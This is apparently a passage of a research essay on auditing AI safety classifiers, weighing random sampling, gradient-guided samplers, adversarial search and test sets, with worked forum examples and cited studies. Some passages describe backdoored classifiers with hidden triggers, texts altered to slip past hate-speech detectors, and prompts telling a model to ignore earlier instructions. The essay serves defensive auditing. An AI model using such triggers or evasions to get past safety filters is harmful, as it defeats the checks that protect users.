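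These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers had already discarded photographs that one of the guards flagged, and they replaced any message that caused a false alarm when paired with the original photograph. The near-zero starting rate results from this selection, so it isn't the guards' usual false-alarm rate. The rates of around 80% apply only if someone is spreading altered images.

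An auditor can use a test set to measure how often the classifier errs on a particular collection of prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4.00% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The rate of wrong flags on other messages depends on how closely they resemble those prompts.

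Reading the errors on a test set can also reveal patterns. *GLiGuard* reports that its classifier flagged some ordinary questions about family gatherings and romantic interest, as well as harmless requests that began by telling a language model to ignore its earlier instructions.

A test set can't reveal errors on content it doesn't contain. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) study classifiers that an attacker has trained to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. They point out that if the test data doesn't include the trigger, such a classifier "can appear fully functional".

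A sampler that mixes well estimates which kinds of input make up the target distribution, and in what proportions. Liu and colleagues argue that sampling avoids the biases people introduce when they collect test data, because the inputs come from the model under test. But the choice of prior can bring those biases back.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior is a language model trained on a forum's posts, and the target is the prior restricted to posts that a violence classifier flags. The flagged posts are of three kinds:

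| Kind of post | Correctly flagged? | Share of the target | Score | Expected number in 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | Yes | 98% | 0.95 | 294 |
| Harmless posts about mower blades | No | 2% | 0.70 | 6 |
| A meaningless string of words | No | One in a million | 0.9999 | 0.0003 |

A search for the highest score leads toward the meaningless string, whereas a sample of 300 independent draws has only a 0.03% chance of including it. The auditor would need about three million draws for a 95% chance.

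The same 300 draws would contain about six blade posts, with a 0.2% chance of containing none. A search might also find a blade post if it started nearby and got stuck on a local peak, but that result would not show that blade posts are 20,000 times as common as the string.

A test set could easily miss both. If the classifier flags 1% of the forum's posts, flagged blade posts make up one post in 5,000, so a random test set of 2,000 posts has a 67% chance of containing none. A test set collected from a forum where nobody discusses gardening would probably contain none, however large it was.

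Raising β does not let the sampler find both errors at once. If the auditor weights each flagged post by its score to the power of β, raising β to 10 reduces the share of blade posts from 2% to 0.1%. The string becomes as common as the threats only when β is about 270, and by then the blade posts have practically disappeared.

The blade posts matter more to ordinary users, who may never write the string. But rare errors matter when someone can exploit them. If the string got threats past the classifier, an attacker who discovered it would use it repeatedly.

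*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument for maximising instead of sampling. Jones and colleagues searched for harmless-looking prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic statements about celebrities, and found hundreds. They note that a statement with a low probability under the model can still appear in use, because deployed systems often favour the most probable words.

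The numbers for sampling in this example assume independent draws, which a trapped chain does not provide.

### When weighting by the score helps

An auditor could also draw inputs at random from the prior. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, work out when weighting a prior by a score makes failures easier to find. Their examples are machines controlled by software, such as a tractor with a trailer, but they use the same form of target, a prior multiplied by exp(β × score). The share of errors changes like this:

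share after weighting = share before × (average weight of the errors / average weight of all inputs)

Weighting therefore helps only if the errors have a higher average weight than inputs in general. If the score is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β = 1, an input's weight is that probability. In the forum example, flagged blade posts are 0.02% of all posts and have a probability of 0.70. If unflagged posts have a probability of 0.01, the average probability over all posts is about 0.019. Weighting makes the blade posts about 36 times as common, or 0.7% of the draws. At β = 20 their share falls to about 0.005%, so random draws from the prior would contain more of them.

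The auditor can also draw posts at random and keep only the flagged ones. If the classifier flags 1% of posts, collecting 300 flagged posts takes about 30,000 classifier scores. A Markov chain that needs 19 steps for the equivalent of one independent draw, like the earlier example with correlations of 0.9, would need 5,700 steps. If each step's gradient takes as long to compute as two or three scores, those steps take as long as 11,400 to 17,100 scores. That saves about half the computation, but tuning and running several chains could easily use up the saving. Random draws are also independent, so the auditor doesn't have to check for convergence.

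If the classifier flags one post in 100,000, finding 300 flagged posts by random drawing means scoring about 30 million posts. A sampling chain that moves well between regions would take far less computation.

### The evidence on safety classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a study using gradient-guided sampling to find errors in a moderation, toxicity or guard model. Researchers have used search instead. *ToxiGen* (2022) paired a language model with a toxicity classifier to produce statements that the classifier gets wrong. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) aimed to find new types of attack, and its results went to the team behind Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, for further training. Both looked for varied errors, but search does not show how common each kind is.

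*Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) is the closest study to use a gradient-based sampler on a text classifier. Liang and Acuna trained a small network to recognise positive film reviews, representing each review as the average of its word embeddings, a list of 100 numbers. They then used a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw 10,000 such lists that the network treated as positive. Female names were farther from these samples than male names, which suggests a gender bias, although they call the result relatively minor.

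They had no practical way to turn an averaged embedding back into a review, so there was no text to read. They measured how far the samples were from each word in a dictionary of positive and negative words, but the distances differed little. The closest word to the positive samples was "wonderful", at an average distance of 0.489, and the farthest was "dreadfully", at 0.513. The third closest was "devilish", which the dictionary lists as negative. Their formula for the target distribution leaves out the prior, so it is unclear what the samples are typical of. They concluded that the chain had mixed because successive samples quickly stopped resembling one another, but this can also happen in a chain trapped in one region.

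Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, obtained readable sentences from two actual safety classifiers without using gradients. Their aim was to work out what a label means when a classifier returns only the label and has no documentation. For each label, they did the following:

1. They asked a language model to write sentences around words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and kept the sentences that received the label. Because the language model rarely wrote harmful sentences, they added some from existing collections.
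2. They picked representative sentences, favouring those that kept the label when slightly reworded, were close to the label's average meaning, and were far from the average meanings of other labels.
3. They generated variations of these sentences and asked a language model to summarise what they had in common.

They tested five classifiers, generating 100 sentences for each label. On average, the classifiers gave 92.24% of the sentences the intended label. The two safety classifiers gave these results:

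| Classifier | Label | Sentences that received the label | Inferred meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Non-toxic | 100% | Responsibility, health |
| Toxicity | Toxic | 91% | Irrationality, harm |
| Jailbreak detector | Clean prompt | 100% | Brightness, relaxation |
| Jailbreak detector | Jailbreak | 84% | Fulfillment, prerequisites |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a language model's safety rules, and that would be hard to guess from "fulfillment, prerequisites". The method worked better on an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The sentences for one label were mostly negative and those for the other mostly positive, so the researchers inferred that it classifies sentiment.

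The 92.24% measures how reliably the sentences receive a label, not whether the label is correct. If a toxicity classifier labelled chess remarks toxic, generating more of them would improve its result on this measure. The second step might also discard such errors, because a chess remark mislabelled as toxic probably resembles non-toxic sentences. Because the researchers selected the sentences for being representative, the proportion of each kind among them doesn't show how common that kind is. For an audit, it would be better to read everything that survives the first step.

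The indirect evidence supports a limited case for sampling. Reading samples suggested that a sentiment classifier relied on positive keywords, and BAYES-TREX found confident errors missing from a test set of drawn shapes. Sampling would probably give similar results on at least some safety classifiers. The jailbreak detector in the *Label Forensics* study is a DistilBERT, like that sentiment classifier, so the existing samplers should run on it with little change. But none of this work shows that sampling finds more blind spots in a safety classifier than other methods for the same effort.

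### Errors that only some readers can see

Recognising a classifier's mistake sometimes requires knowing how a community talks. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or solidarity. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems tested were four moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API.

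The researchers measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that called every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only when the researchers supplied definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. OpenAI's moderation model made errors in both directions, giving many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory posts a hate score near zero.

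Some of this disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, which a system can't determine from the post alone. WildGuard's developers also designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. Still, a platform that used it to remove posts would have removed every reclaimed use in this collection.

A better policy did not necessarily help the systems distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. When Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma a policy that allowed reclaimed language, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It identified more of the reclaimed posts but risked missing more abuse.

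A sampler might well return posts like these, because the classifiers score them highly. But readers from outside the community could easily think that the classifier had flagged them correctly. In this study, the researchers found the errors because they knew which words to ask about and used annotators who understood them. As with coded threats, the readers have to understand the community's speech, and the prior has to cover it.

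### A fair comparison

To find out whether sampling is worth the effort, researchers would have to compare it with the alternatives on the same classifiers. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026), which aims to find whole regions of errors instead of single errors, offers a useful model for such a comparison. In one set of tests, the "errors" were the highest 5% of a mathematical function's values, so the researchers could check how much of the region each method found. They gave each method 650 queries and repeated every run 30 times. On two functions with 100 inputs, their own method correctly identified at most 20 to 23% of the region. They also report that ordinary optimisation attacks recovered less of the error region than their method, even when they kept every input the attacks had tried.

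A comparison for safety classifiers could go like this:

1. Choose several openly available safety classifiers. Make copies with planted blind spots, and clean copies as controls. Include both false alarms and missed harm, and vary how common the blind spots are and how strongly the classifier favours the wrong answer.
2. Run four methods on each classifier: a sampler with an accept-or-reject test, random draws from the same prior that keep only inputs with the verdict under study, plain gradient ascent with many restarts, and an established adversarial search. For missed harm, restrict the prior to harmful content and look for inputs that the classifier passes.
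3. Allow each method the same number of gradient evaluations. Count tuning, rejected proposals and every rung of a tempering ladder. For methods that use only scores, convert the allowance using measured computing time.
4. Give each method's output to readers for the same number of hours. The readers should not know which method produced it or what the planted blind spots are.
5. Test every suspected blind spot on new, ordinary inputs with matched controls, and ask people to check the true category of each input.
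6. Count the distinct blind spots that pass this test, and repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds.

Nobody has a complete list of a classifier's natural blind spots, so planting some is the only way to tell how many a method missed. Planted ones may be unusually easy to find, though, so the comparison needs natural ones too.

Human confirmation matters because some apparent errors are correct classifications. *HateBench* (2025) altered hateful texts to get them past hate speech detectors, then asked people whether the results were still hateful. Excluding one type of attack, people judged 71.4% to 100% of the altered texts still hateful. At the low end, more than a quarter of the apparent misses were texts that were no longer hateful.

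The researchers should count distinct blind spots because one search can return hundreds of versions of the same error, so five hundred posts about mower blades would count as one finding. They could treat two findings as the same if changing the cue for one also removes the errors in the other. Average distance between the inputs would be a poor substitute for this count. Gibson and colleagues used it as one measure of variety, but note that it favours inputs at the edge of a region.

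*Where World Models Break* (2026), which looks for failures in networks that predict how an environment will change, has a useful list of what to report about each failure, including the input, the search budget, the result on new data, and the results on similar valid inputs. A sampler also estimates how common each kind of error is, so the comparison should check those estimates against the known proportions of the planted blind spots.

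Sampling should do best on blind spots that are fairly common under the prior and have middling scores, while search should do best on rare ones with extreme scores. It would therefore be no surprise if search found more of the rare ones. The strongest evidence against sampling would be that random draws from the same prior found just as many distinct, confirmed blind spots, because the gradients and the Markov chain would then have added nothing. It would also count against sampling if gradient ascent with restarts found everything the sampler found, including the common errors with middling scores.

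The comparison would need many planted blind spots to give a clear result. Suppose there are 40, and sampling finds 12 that gradient ascent misses, while gradient ascent finds 4 that sampling misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

### Which method to use first

Until someone runs such a comparison, the choice depends on the auditor's question and access to the classifier.

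| Question | Access needed | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the classifier err on our users' posts? | Yes-or-no flags | Label a random sample of posts |
| Does it misread a particular community? | Yes-or-no flags | Ask members of the community to write or label test cases |
| What does an undocumented label mean? | Yes-or-no flags | Collect varied sentences that receive the label |
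| What harmless content does it flag most often? | Yes-or-no flags and a supply of posts | Read a random sample of flagged posts |
| Can someone deliberately evade it or trigger false alarms? | Scores, or preferably the weights | Adversarial search |
| Does it respond to cues that are rare in the available posts? | The weights, or scores and a surrogate | Sampling |

An auditor can answer most questions about a classifier's error rates from its decisions alone. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes audits in which the auditor queries a classifier on a fixed pool of examples, one at a time, and sees either just its decisions or both its decisions and its scores. The decisions are enough to compare how the classifier treats different groups, so the auditor doesn't need a sampler or gradients for that comparison.

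An operator with full access should start by reading 300 randomly chosen flagged posts, which will probably reveal any kind of false alarm that makes up at least 1% of flagged posts. If people have a reason to attack the classifier, adversarial search should come next, because attackers will look for rare errors too. Sampling the inputs the classifier treats as typical is worth trying after that, to find cues that are too rare to appear in a few hundred posts and too weak for adversarial search to tend to select.

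To find harmful content the classifier misses, the operator should start with posts that users reported and the classifier passed, and with labelled examples of each kind of prohibited content. If these turn up few misses, the next step is a sampler restricted to harmful content, where the law allows it.
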